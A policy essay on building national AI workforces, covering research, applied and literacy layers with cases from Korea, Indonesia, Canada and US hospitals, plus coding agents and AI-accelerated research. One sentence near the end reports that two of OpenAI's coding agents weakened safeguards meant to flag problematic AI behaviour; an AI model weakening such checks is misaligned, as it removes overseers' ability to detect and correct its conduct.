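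Some American companies already use AI models developed in other countries. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the November 2026 report by the two House committees names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as users of Chinese open models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day, and that one summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers.

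The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. Airbnb therefore gets much of the benefit of Alibaba's research without employing Alibaba's researchers, as Ding would expect. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes companies elsewhere adopting Chinese models too.

Airbnb's case shows the value of the applied layer. The company could customise a foreign model, control how it ran and connect it to its support system because it had engineers who knew how. A company without them would have to buy a finished product. The case does not show that a country can manage without a research layer, because Airbnb is based in the United States, which has one of the world's strongest.

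Using foreign models also carries risks because they can be hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months. The committees compare this to the equipment that small American carriers bought from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE because it was affordable and worked. Removing it took years and billions of dollars.

The comparison is imperfect. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer cuts off the user, and running it in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But the user might not get the next version, and the committees say that Chinese developers have begun trying to make money from their open models. They also warn that ordinary tests may not detect how the models differ in behaviour and security. Companies that depend on foreign models therefore need someone who can examine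 them closely, which is a reason to have some researchers at home.

### Twenty researchers for 25 billion won

South Korea wants to build its own frontier models, and is preparing to pay for the people. From 2027 the science ministry plans to help bring top Korean AI researchers home from abroad, separately from the education ministry's wider plan. Money Today's *15 billion won per person, come back to Korea* describes the scheme. (The headline is a mistranslation, and the real figure is 1.5 billion.) The ministry calculated the first year's budget as follows:

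20 researchers × 1.5 billion won a year × 10/12 of a year = 25 billion won

The scheme would therefore provide about $1 million a year for each researcher, which can cover research costs as well as salary. The ministry will put the money into the state-owned Korea Development Bank, which will invest it in Korean AI companies, and the companies will do the recruiting. The state might get some of the money back from these investments. The scheme is due to run until 2030 with 25 billion won a year, enough for fewer than 17 researchers at the planned rate.

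In their first year, the 20 researchers will cost about as much as the same ministry budgeted for its ten AI-core universities in 2026. The spending may be worthwhile if they help build a model that thousands of Korean companies use, but much of it will be lost if a few of them leave after two years.

Even 1.5 billion won may not be enough, since the Chinese company Xiaomi reportedly offered around 2 billion won a year to Luo Fuli, who had worked on one of DeepSeek's models. Companies bid this much because they expect to profit from a star researcher, so taxpayers need a separate reason to help them. The usual one is that others benefit from what a researcher discovers and teaches. That is a good reason to fund a professor who publishes her results, but a weaker one to subsidise a company that keeps its results secret. Ordinary engineers also spread what they know when they change jobs, and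 companies have less reason to pay for their training if a competitor can hire them the next year.

### Where top AI researchers train and work

The best recent data come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which traced the careers of more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. It continues a series that began with the 2019 conference. The 2019 figures below come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025).

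| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |

(Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different shares of workers for 2022, 42% and 28%, but the trend is the same.)

Nearly all of the top researchers working in China in 2025 took their first degree there, whereas about two thirds of those working in the United States took theirs elsewhere. Of all the top researchers, 57% had a first degree from China, and 69% of those graduates worked there. They made up 39% of the total, and China employed 41% in all. Only 13% had a first degree from the United States. Although 89% of those graduates worked there, they made up just 12% of the total, while the United States employed 34%.

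A country that relies on immigrant researchers can see its share of elite talent fall even when most of them stay. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China and were working in the United States in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. The American share fell because China trained many more researchers and a growing proportion of them never left. Tighter US visa rules probably contributed. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the Trump administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which many skilled foreign workers use.

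A country can still lose a lot when only a few people leave. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. He founded Moonshot AI, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models.

The Hoover Institution found that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. This seems to contradict the finding that most researchers stayed in the United States, but the Hoover study started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most of them were bound to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States and checked who later left, which is a much better way to estimate how many leave, although they could not include anyone who arrived after 2019.

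The NeurIPS figures also have a weakness, because they omit companies that stop publishing their best research, and the leading American laboratories have commercial reasons to stop. Google fell from first place in 2022, and Peking and Tsinghua universities now lead the list of institutions. Some of that change could reflect what companies publish rather than whom they employ.

Attracting foreign researchers is hard even for a country with money and good laboratories. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers lucrative grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the country has had trouble recruiting them. For every 30 researchers from China who worked in the United States in 2025, only one American worked in China. China also lost more researchers than it gained overall. Chinese companies are now giving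 engineers shares to keep them, according to Stan.

Smaller countries can do well at keeping researchers. South Korea kept 77% of its top researchers, compared with 60% for Europe. Its science university, KAIST, ranked third in the world, and Singapore has two universities in the top 20. Retention greatly affects the cost of each researcher who stays. If a doctorate costs EUR 120,000, as in the earlier example, a country that keeps 60% of its graduates pays EUR 200,000 for each one who stays. At the American rate of 89%, it would pay about EUR 135,000.

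### Doctorates, engineers and literacy together

Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues at Georgetown University (2021) proposed in *U.S. AI Workforce* that the United States should support every layer of its AI workforce instead of choosing between them. They set three goals for national policy: more people with AI doctorates, a steady and diverse supply of technical workers without doctorates, and AI literacy for everyone, starting in school. They thought American policy had been too fragmented, with some officials focused on top researchers and immigration and others on science teaching in schools.

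Their evidence on shortages favours elite research more than Ding's theory does. Demand for computer and information research scientists seemed to exceed supply, while the evidence was mixed for software developers and data scientists, and the team found no gap for project managers. Employers said that top researchers with doctorates were much harder to recruit than other technical staff, but the team interviewed only ten companies, a year before ChatGPT. Nor does a shortage settle the argument with Ding, because employers can want more researchers than they can find at current pay even if another 20 engineers would do more for the whole economy than another researcher.

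Gehlhaus and colleagues found that employers hiring for the applied layer insisted on four-year degrees, an obstacle that more courses alone would not remove. None of the employers interviewed used certificates to choose whom to hire, partly because they could not tell which ones were good. The team proposed common standards for certificates and suggested that the federal government change its own hiring rules to set an example. They also recommended scholarships, tax credits for training and more use of community colleges. Their first recommendation was for one White House office to coordinate all of this. A 2012 study counted between 105 and 254 federal programmes for science and technology education, depending on the definition used.

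The three goals do not determine how to divide the money. Outside the United States and China, a government could start from the jobs that only researchers can do. Suppose a country wants 5,000 applied graduates a year from master's programmes and needs one research-active lecturer for every 25. That makes 200 lecturers. Add 50 people to evaluate models for the state, and the research layer needs 250. If each works for 25 years, the country has to replace ten a year, and at Europe's retention rate it would have to train about 17. Their doctorates would cost about EUR 2 million a year. (Apart from the retention rate, these numbers are illustrative, and they leave out salaries and computing.)

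Training the 5,000 applied graduates would cost far more than that at almost any price for a master's degree. Funding research on this scale therefore takes very little money from the broad skill base. The two goals start to conflict when a government tries to compete at the frontier, where it must pay for huge amounts of computing power and bid against Xiaomi for people like Luo Fuli.

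## What goes wrong when one layer is funded without the others?

Khatri and Khanal warn that a country gets less for its money if one layer develops far ahead of the others. It may have sophisticated researchers but too few people who can deploy AI, which is close to the diffusion deficit that Ding saw in China. Or it may have millions of people using AI tools but too few who can keep the systems running. Khatri and Khanal give no figures, but simple arithmetic is enough to work out when the warning holds.

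### A small model

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 builders, each of whom can maintain one AI system for 500 users. Together they can serve 50,000 people. If the government trains a million people to use AI, 950,000 of them will have no maintained system to use. Training a second million without adding builders would only raise that number to 1.95 million.

The number of people served is the number of trained users or 500 times the number of builders, whichever is smaller. A country can therefore also have too many builders. With 4,000, it could serve two million people, but half of that capacity would go unused until it trained more users.

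Suppose people can also buy a ready-made foreign tool, such as a chatbot, that meets the needs of 800,000 of the million. The other 200,000 still need a local system. They might be nurses whose summaries have to come from their own hospital's records.

| | Left without a system, 100 builders | Left without a system, 200 builders | Builders needed to serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign tool | 950,000 | 900,000 | 2,000 |
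| Foreign tool suits 800,000 people | 150,000 | 100,000 | 400 |

The foreign tool helps 16 times as many people as doubling the builders. But once the country has the tool, doubling the builders removes a third of the remaining gap, compared with about a twentieth without it. Ready-made tools therefore reduce the number of builders a country needs without making the first few hundred less useful.

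The result depends heavily on the figure of 500 users per builder. If each builder could support 10,000 users, 100 builders would be enough for a million. Hospitals that share one summary tool need fewer engineers than hospitals that each build their own, although someone still has to connect the tool to each hospital's records. A government short of builders could gain as much from shared systems as from more training places.

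The model also assumes that employers want AI and can pay for it. In the real cases below, that assumption often fails.

### Many users and few builders in Indonesia

Indonesia is consistently among the top three countries by number of weekly AI users, according to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist. But it is only in the top 30 for developers who use OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model (Tasyarani, 2025, *As users surge, Indonesia falls short on AI talent*).

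These rankings are a rough guide to the two layers. Indonesia has the world's fourth-largest population, so it should rank high on any count of users or developers, and a place somewhere in the top 30 for developers looks weak. However, OpenAI's ranking leaves out anyone who builds on another company's model or on a free one. OpenAI, Chatterji's employer, also sells API access, so he has a commercial reason to see room for growth.

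The government did not create this gap by funding literacy and neglecting builders. Most users probably started on their own, because chatbots are free and easy to open. *Komdigi Sebut Adopsi AI di Indonesia Tinggi, tapi Kemampuan Pengguna Masih Tertinggal* (Prayoga, 2026) reports that the communications ministry thinks people's ability to use AI lags behind their adoption of it. Indonesia therefore has many users but not necessarily a strong literacy layer.

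A lack of skills explains only part of the shortage of developers. Irzan Raditya, who runs the Indonesian company Kata.ai, told Tasyarani that investors have little interest in AI. He put funding for Indonesia's entire digital sector at $323 million, compared with $97 billion for American AI start-ups alone. Start-ups also struggle to get specialised chips, cloud computing and suitable data. Iga Narendra, who founded an AI research agency, said that university laboratories wait two to three years for equipment, although a suitable computer costs at most about $1,850. At that price, slow purchasing is probably as much to blame as lack of money. Narendra also thought that many new developers were weak in mathematics. More teaching could fix that, but graduates would still need computers and employers.

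Even the size of the shortage is unclear. The ministry expects Indonesia to need 12 million digital workers by 2030. Tasyarani reports that the country can supply about 3 million, which would leave a gap of 9 million. Azhar, in *Indonesia aims to build AI sovereignty through the AI Talent Factory*, puts the supply from formal education at 9.3 million and the gap at about 3 million. One report may have confused the gap with the supply. The smaller gap matches the official estimate of 3 million. A planner who used the larger one would train about three times as many people as needed.

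The AI Talent Factory, a ministry programme run with universities, addresses several of these obstacles together. In the first round, students at Brawijaya University adapted open models to find online gambling sites. They collected and cleaned the data themselves, then trained and tested the model. The ministry and the university supply chips, and some of the mentors come from Google DeepMind and the University of Tokyo. OpenAI's count of developers would not capture the students' work.

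The government immediately adopted the gambling-detection model, but about one in ten of the several hundred domains the model identified had no links to gambling. The ministry plans to use the results for takedowns, so it needs officials who know the error rate and check each site before blocking it.

### Strong research and weak adoption in Canada

Canada funded the research layer first. In 2017 it launched a national AI strategy with C$125 million over five years, mainly to attract and train researchers. A second phase provides C$443.8 million between 2021 and 2031. About 56% of this goes to researchers and their computing power, and about 42% to industry clusters and to the national AI institutes' work with businesses. Most of the rest is for technical standards. These figures come from the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) by Innovation, Science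 and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the responsible department.

The research money produced results. Researchers with chairs funded by the strategy supervised 310 graduates in 2023–24, almost double the target of 160 set for 2026, and Canada published more AI papers per person in 2024 than any other country except one. The business money arrived late, and by 2023–24 the government had paid the clusters about C$21 million of a planned C$48 million.

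The share of Canadian businesses that used AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1% in spring 2024 to 12.2% in 2025 and 19.2% in 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) aims to raise the share from its 2025 level to 60% by 2034. If the share kept rising by seven percentage points a year, it would reach 60% in 2032. Part of Canada's imbalance may therefore be an ordinary delay between invention and use.

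Much of this use is shallow. In a December 2025 Bank of Canada survey, more than two thirds of business leaders used AI themselves in a typical week, but only 8% of businesses used it significantly in their core operations. Another 50% used it there to a low or moderate degree. The combined 58% is three times Statistics Canada's figure from a few months later, so the results depend heavily on how the question is worded and which firms are surveyed.

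Most firms outside this group do not blame a lack of skills. In 2025, 78.1% of businesses with no plans to adopt AI said it was not relevant to their goods or services, and 11.3% said they did not know enough about what it could do (Statistics Canada, 2025). In 2026, businesses named privacy or cybersecurity (13.4%) and cost (10.6%) as obstacles more often than a lack of skilled workers.

ISED calls this answer a "translation problem" rather than resistance to AI, because it believes these firms are waiting for applications that solve real problems in their own sector. For the country as a whole, it names low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints" on deeper use of AI, and cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 44th of 47 countries for AI training and literacy. Low literacy could also explain some of the "not relevant" answers, since an owner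 who has never seen AI sort invoices may well think it is irrelevant to her business. Future Skills Centre's *Bridging the AI skills gap in small and medium-sized organizations in Canada* (2026) reports that only 31% of such firms could clearly name the specific skills they would need.

But some of the owners are surely right that AI is not relevant to them. About 41% of businesses with one to four employees said so, compared with 21% of those with 100 or more, and a roofing company with three staff may have little use for it. Hall (2026), in *AI in Canada*, points to Canada's smaller firms and its weak investment in intangible assets such as software and data. Opinions are also changing without much help from courses. The share of businesses with no plans to use AI fell from 71.8% in 2024 to 52.7% in 2026, according to *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026).

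Skills matter more once a firm has started using AI. Of the companies that worked with the national AI institutes, 34% named a lack of skilled workers as one of their biggest challenges, and demand for the institutes' training exceeded supply. Yam News's *AI Adoption by Canadian Companies Nears 20%* (2026) reports that Kevin d'Entremont, head of the industry association TECHNATION, considers the shortage of advanced skills, such as organising a company's data, the biggest obstacle to deeper use. TECHNATION had an interest in the issue because it was about to hold a conference on skills and publish a guide for employers, but his view fits what the institutes' partners reported.

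Data may matter even more. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarises Li and Liu's comparison of firms in 2019 and 2021. Firms that already used data analytics were 15 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than firms that did not. The difference was three percentage points for firms that trained staff in information technology.

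Li and Liu also found that AI adopters were 16.8% more productive than similar firms. The difference shrank to 10.2% after they accounted for each firm's earlier productivity. After they also accounted for research, cloud computing, data analytics, robotics and training, it fell to 5.1% and was no longer statistically significant. A firm that adopts AI without the other investments should probably not expect the full 16.8%, although the data predate ChatGPT and current tools need far less preparation.

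Canada's gap therefore comes mainly from weak demand, followed by problems with data and money. A lack of skills holds back the firms that have already begun. Spending less on research would not have closed the gap. The second phase gives C$208 million over ten years to the body that funds the research chairs, or about 50 cents per Canadian a year. The new strategy raises the number of chairs from 130 to nearly 200 and puts much larger sums into adoption, including C$500 million in financing for smaller firms and another C$500 million for regional programmes.

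### Builders without informed managers or users

A public-sector project can also fail despite having plenty of builders. In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center, a public hospital in Texas, began developing a tool with IBM to advise doctors on cancer treatment. By 2016 the hospital had spent about $62 million, but doctors were not using the tool to treat patients. The University of Texas System's auditors found that the hospital had moved to a new electronic record system during the project and had not connected the tool to it. They also criticised how managers had awarded and overseen the contracts.

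The auditors did not judge whether the software gave good advice, so technical faults may also have contributed. Money and engineers were not scarce, but the hospital needed a manager who knew that a tool built around one record system would not automatically work with another.

Michigan's unemployment agency had too few people checking its software. From 2013 it used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, often without any member of staff looking at the case. The state later reviewed the accusations and found that about 85% of the roughly 40,000 made without staff involvement were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which staff had played some part. MiDAS was not AI in today's sense, but the same thing could happen with a language model.

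Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison does not show exactly how many errors they prevented, but they clearly let many through. A literacy course might have helped them, but it could not have helped with the 40,000 cases that nobody looked at. Preventing errors in those cases was the job of the managers who decided how much the software could do by itself.

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto had better results with CHARTWatch, which warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. ISED cites a study in which unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the hospital turned the system on, though other changes at the hospital could have contributed. Still, an alert helps only if a nurse takes it seriously enough to check on the patient, and nurses also have to keep watching patients for whom no alert sounds.

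Executives seem to get less AI training than their staff. Of the Canadian businesses that used AI in 2026, 32.0% had trained existing employees in it and 21.6% had trained executives. *AI oversight is growing faster than board expertise in Canada* (Kervin, 2026) reports that only 6% of directors at the country's 60 largest listed companies met researchers' criteria for AI literacy. These figures cover companies rather than public agencies, but company boards make the same kind of decision that went wrong at MD Anderson.

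### Can a country import the layer it lacks?

The main objection to the imbalance argument is that a country does not need all three layers at home. It can download an open model, rent computing power from a foreign cloud company, buy finished software or recruit engineers from abroad. Khatri and Khanal accept much of this, since they ask only that a government have access to frontier expertise "through national or global research ecosystems".

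The reply is strongest for research, because much of what researchers produce can be shared between countries as files. Brawijaya's students could adapt a model invented outside Indonesia, but they had to collect data about Indonesian gambling sites themselves, since no foreign laboratory was likely to do it.

Applied work is harder to import. A foreign supplier can maintain a chatbot for everyone, but connecting it to one hospital's records usually takes people who know that hospital. Large firms can pay for outside help more easily than small ones. Among Canadian businesses that used AI, 30.2% of those with 100 or more employees hired consultants or vendors, compared with 10.7% of those with fewer than five. Immigration can also fill posts, as Singapore expects, but an engineer who moves from Jakarta to Singapore makes Indonesia's shortage worse.

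A country cannot import AI literacy, because its own workers have to learn it even if the courses come from abroad. If a government has to rely on other countries for one layer, that layer should therefore be research, and the government should keep enough system-builders at home to adapt what it imports.

Relying on imports is risky. Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, and companies store sensitive data where foreign law applies. ISED worries that a foreign government could restrict or withdraw these services. In July 2026, an Indonesian deputy minister said that his country was "nowhere" in the AI supply chain and that other countries were turning technology chokepoints into weapons (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*). In *AI boom*, Abdurohman (2026) worries more about money, and expects Indonesia's neighbours to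 capture most of the value unless Indonesia starts making technology as well as buying it.

A government could weigh the risk of relying on a foreign AI service with a calculation like this one, which uses invented numbers. Suppose the foreign service costs $20 per user a year, a domestic one costs $60, and losing the foreign one would cost $500 per user in disruption and replacement. Importing saves $40 a year, so it is cheaper as long as the chance of losing access in any year is below 8% (40 ÷ 500). If the country has engineers who can switch to another supplier quickly, the loss might cost only $100 per user. Importing would then be cheaper as long as that chance is below 40%, before counting the engineers' salaries.

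The applied layer therefore works partly as insurance, and it is cheaper than building everything at home. Canada could not become self-sufficient soon even if it wanted to. ISED cites an estimate that Canadian companies will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, while the domestic data centres under negotiation would provide 0.85 gigawatts by then, or about 15%. The government's policy is to build key capabilities at home where possible, and otherwise to work with allies or buy. That is reasonable if the government decides which services it could not do without, which probably include hospital records but not a tool for drafting newsletters.

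### How to detect an imbalance early

Khatri and Khanal want governments to combine data from training providers, employers and the bodies that issue credentials, because ordinary labour surveys do not show who can do what with AI. Building such a system would take years, but four simpler indicators could give a warning sooner.

| Indicator | Possible warning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People in each layer on the same date | Users multiply while builders and shared systems do not | Course completions are not people, and "AI jobs" can mix the layers |
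| Each layer's share of spending | One layer gets nearly all the money for several years | A doctorate costs far more than a short course |
| Vacancies, sorted by duty | Builders' posts stay open for months | Firms that see no use for AI advertise nothing |
| Emigration after training | Many graduates leave within a few years | A small number of departures can matter a great deal |

In Canada, ISED counts 150,000 jobs "directly associated with AI", which presumably include salespeople and managers as well as people who build AI systems. Statistics Canada will publish new figures on how businesses use AI from 2027, under a programme that also covers workers and the general public. Those figures would be much more useful for planning if they included a count of builders.

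Indicators of emigration are easy to misread. Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019 to 3% in 2022, but its research workforce grew over those years, though more slowly than other countries'. In ISED's survey, 61% of the researchers with funded chairs had considered a post abroad. They had all accepted a Canadian one, so the figure mostly shows how strong the competition was. Tracking where each year's doctoral graduates work one, three and five years later would be more informative.

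The indicators are most useful together. If jobs for builders stay open for months while trained users have no suitable tool, the country probably needs more builders. If builders are emigrating and few employers are advertising jobs, training more builders would mainly benefit other countries, and the government should first find out why employers aren't hiring. Indonesia's funding figures suggest it should check for this second pattern before it trains 30,000 developers a year.

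Spending shares are the easiest figures to collect but the weakest evidence by themselves, because there is no correct split. Sudden changes in the shares are more informative than their levels, and so is money that a government has promised to one layer but not paid out, such as the C$27 million that Canada's clusters had still not received in 2023–24.

A government could also measure the gap in the model directly by asking a sample of people, six months after they finish an AI course, whether they have an AI system at work that suits their job and whether they know whom to call when it breaks.

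## Do fixed layers still make sense when AI writes software and does research?

Some people in that survey would now answer that they built the AI system themselves and that nobody else knows how it works. A coding agent, an AI program that writes, runs and corrects software, can turn a plain-language description into a working tool the same afternoon. Collins Dictionary chose "vibe coding", the popular name for this, as its word of the year for 2025. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) uses the term both for professionals who direct agents and for people who cannot program. If a nurse can build software, the ability to build no longer separates the applied layer from the literacy layer.

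### What people without engineering training build

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew 137-fold among individual customers and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026. These multiples are large partly because the starting numbers were small. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that even in June, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days. In organisations the share was 17.3%.

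At OpenAI, more than a quarter of what Codex produced for staff in business functions was engineering or coding. Non-technical staff automated tasks, converted data, and built and debugged small tools. OpenAI is an unusually easy place to do this, because employees have unlimited use of the agent and plenty of colleagues who can help when they get stuck. All six people who wrote the Codex study also worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors, and OpenAI sells Codex.

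The faults are easier to see in public applications. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the code. Over 96% were web applications. They randomly chose 200 that were live on the internet and found 1,186 security faults, an average of about six per application. Only 9% had none, and about two thirds of the faults were serious or critical.

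Many of the faults concerned access. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information because it did not properly check who was requesting it. The early version of Duke's Scout also lacked its own check on who could see which patient's record, but Duke had testers who looked for that kind of fault. A nurse who builds a handover tool alone would see that it works and might never check whether a stranger could open it.

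Deng and colleagues did not audit applications written by people for comparison, so the 91% does not show that agents write less secure software than programmers do. Some of the creators were probably programmers. The agents were also older than today's. Asking for software fit for real use and adding security measures to the agent's set-up each reduced the faults, but some remained.

A much smaller share of applications leaks private data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with four popular tools. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* summarises WIRED's account of the same research, which reports more than 5,000 applications with practically no security and close to 2,000 that seemed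 to expose private data. On either count, most of what people publish is harmless, perhaps because it holds nothing worth stealing. RedAccess benefits from the attention because it sells protection against such leaks, but even 2,000 exposed applications would be a lot.

### Does the applied layer shrink?

Writing code is only part of an engineer's work. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and put it into service. The economics blog post *Where is the acceleration of science?* (jamesbrandecon, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases.

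Suppose a hospital's engineers build ten tools a year and spend 100 hours on each, 40 of them writing code. If agents cut the coding time to four hours per tool, the year's work falls from 1,000 hours to 640. Now suppose nurses use agents to build 40 small tools, and an engineer needs nine hours to check each one. That adds 360 hours, so the engineers are as busy as before but spend more than a third of their time checking the nurses' tools. If the nurses built 80, the hospital would need more engineers than it did before it had agents.

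Agents can take over some of the checking too. In the security study, AI auditors and some human sorting produced 2,125 distinct suspected faults. Another agent investigated them and kept 1,287, and two human experts then removed only about 100 more. If agents reduced the nine hours of checking to three, the engineers' total in the example would fall to 760 hours, and the applied layer could shrink by about a quarter. So the answer depends on whether demand for new tools grows faster than checking time falls, and nobody has measured that for a whole country.

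The best reply to the objection is to separate the literacy and applied layers by responsibility for other people instead of by who builds software. A nurse whose tool only drafts her own notes can check every result, so she belongs in the literacy layer. If 50 colleagues come to rely on the tool, someone has to control access, test it whenever the model changes and take responsibility when it fails. That work belongs in the applied layer, regardless of who wrote the tool's instructions. Duke already follows a version of this rule by asking for more evidence as more clinicians share a saved instruction.

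The line also affects how practitioners are counted. If Singapore counted everyone who had built something with an agent, it could announce 15,000 practitioners without gaining anyone able to secure a hospital's records. Its separate group of AI bilingual workers makes that mistake less likely. The literacy layer needs an extra lesson, because anyone who can publish an application needs to know how to check who else can open it and when to stop and call an engineer.

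### What OpenAI's 46% measures

AI is changing the research layer as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) studies how agents speed up the company's own AI research. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Each percentage is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand to agents, and excludes tasks they kept for themselves. An agent succeeds if it finishes a task without human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The 46% therefore does not measure the share of OpenAI's research that agents do, or how many fewer researchers the company would need.

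An example with invented numbers shows how much time such a success rate might save. Suppose a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks in a week and the agents complete 46% of that work, saving her about 14 hours. If she spends half an hour explaining and checking each task, the net saving is about nine hours. She might save more if the failed attempts leave something useful behind, or less if she has to fix their mistakes.

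OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If 5% of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If 43% are easy, it is 46%, even though the agents have not improved. The real gap between kinds of task is similar. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

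A change in the mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because other evidence points the same way. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that public models were rapidly improving at the abilities most relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR also assessed Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. By Anthropic's own index, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision,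 and Claude supplied some of the ratings. All of these figures come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### How many researchers does a country need now?

OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken at face value, that answer means six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without. A company could then employ fewer people, or keep all ten and do more research. OpenAI increased its effort in at least one area, as the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires.

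People are still needed for their judgement, and a common reply to the objection is that they always will be. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they also said that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas. A government should not base a ten-year plan on the assumption that they will.

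A stronger reply is based on what researchers outside the leading companies do. In the earlier example of a country with 250 researchers, 200 taught the next engineers and 50 tested models for the state. OpenAI's percentages do not cover lecturing, and more automated research could give the 50 testers more to test. In October, OpenAI published a large set of AI-generated mathematics, then withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others the next day. The same month, it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The state has more reason to have its own testers if other models did much of the work of developing the model it buys.

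The larger change for such a country may be the cost of equipping its researchers. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Giving the same to all 250 researchers would cost $150 million a year, while training their replacements costs about EUR 2 million. University lecturers would surely use far less, but even a tenth would cost $15 million a year. A plan that pays for doctorates but not for AI use could produce researchers who cannot keep up with their field.

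Doctorates also take too long for a precise target. A student who starts now will finish around 2030, while the agents' success rate doubled in seven months. Still, training too many researchers is a smaller mistake than training too few. If a country trains 25 people a year instead of the 17 it needs, the extra eight cost just under EUR 1 million. If it trains too few, it needs at least four years to correct this, or has to compete for foreign researchers. That favours a small, steady research layer whose intake the government reviews every year, rather than a fixed number for 2035.

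### The missing first jobs

Khatri and Khanal say that nobody has to move from one layer of their pyramid to the next, but some people want to, and employers need them to. An engineer who keeps a hospital's AI running usually began with small jobs, such as fixing minor faults or writing tests, and learned to judge other people's code by writing a lot of her own. AI agents now do these small jobs well. If employers stop hiring beginners, the layers could become fixed ranks, with most people stuck where they started.

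The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a hospital group has 20 senior engineers, loses two a year, and replaces them with juniors who have four years' experience. If it hires its last juniors in 2026, it will still have 20 seniors at the end of 2030. After that it loses two a year. If it notices in 2031 and starts hiring again, the first new seniors will be ready in 2035, by which time it will have 12 left. Each employer may also hope that somebody else will train the beginners. (If agents can do the seniors' work by 2035, the group will have saved money, but it cannot know that in 2026.)

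It is unclear whether AI has begun to close off entry-level jobs. SCSP, the policy organisation that wants a new middle class of AI practitioners, and the chipmaker NVIDIA set up a task force to examine the American evidence. Its final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* (2 December 2026), found that entry-level hiring had stalled in some fields, but that the causes were contested and that AI adoption coincided with job creation. A company may stop hiring beginners because an agent can do their work, or because higher interest rates have made it expensive to expand. The task force saw no mass unemployment and suggested that AI may mainly change the tasks within jobs, in which case the work could change substantially while the number of jobs stays the same.

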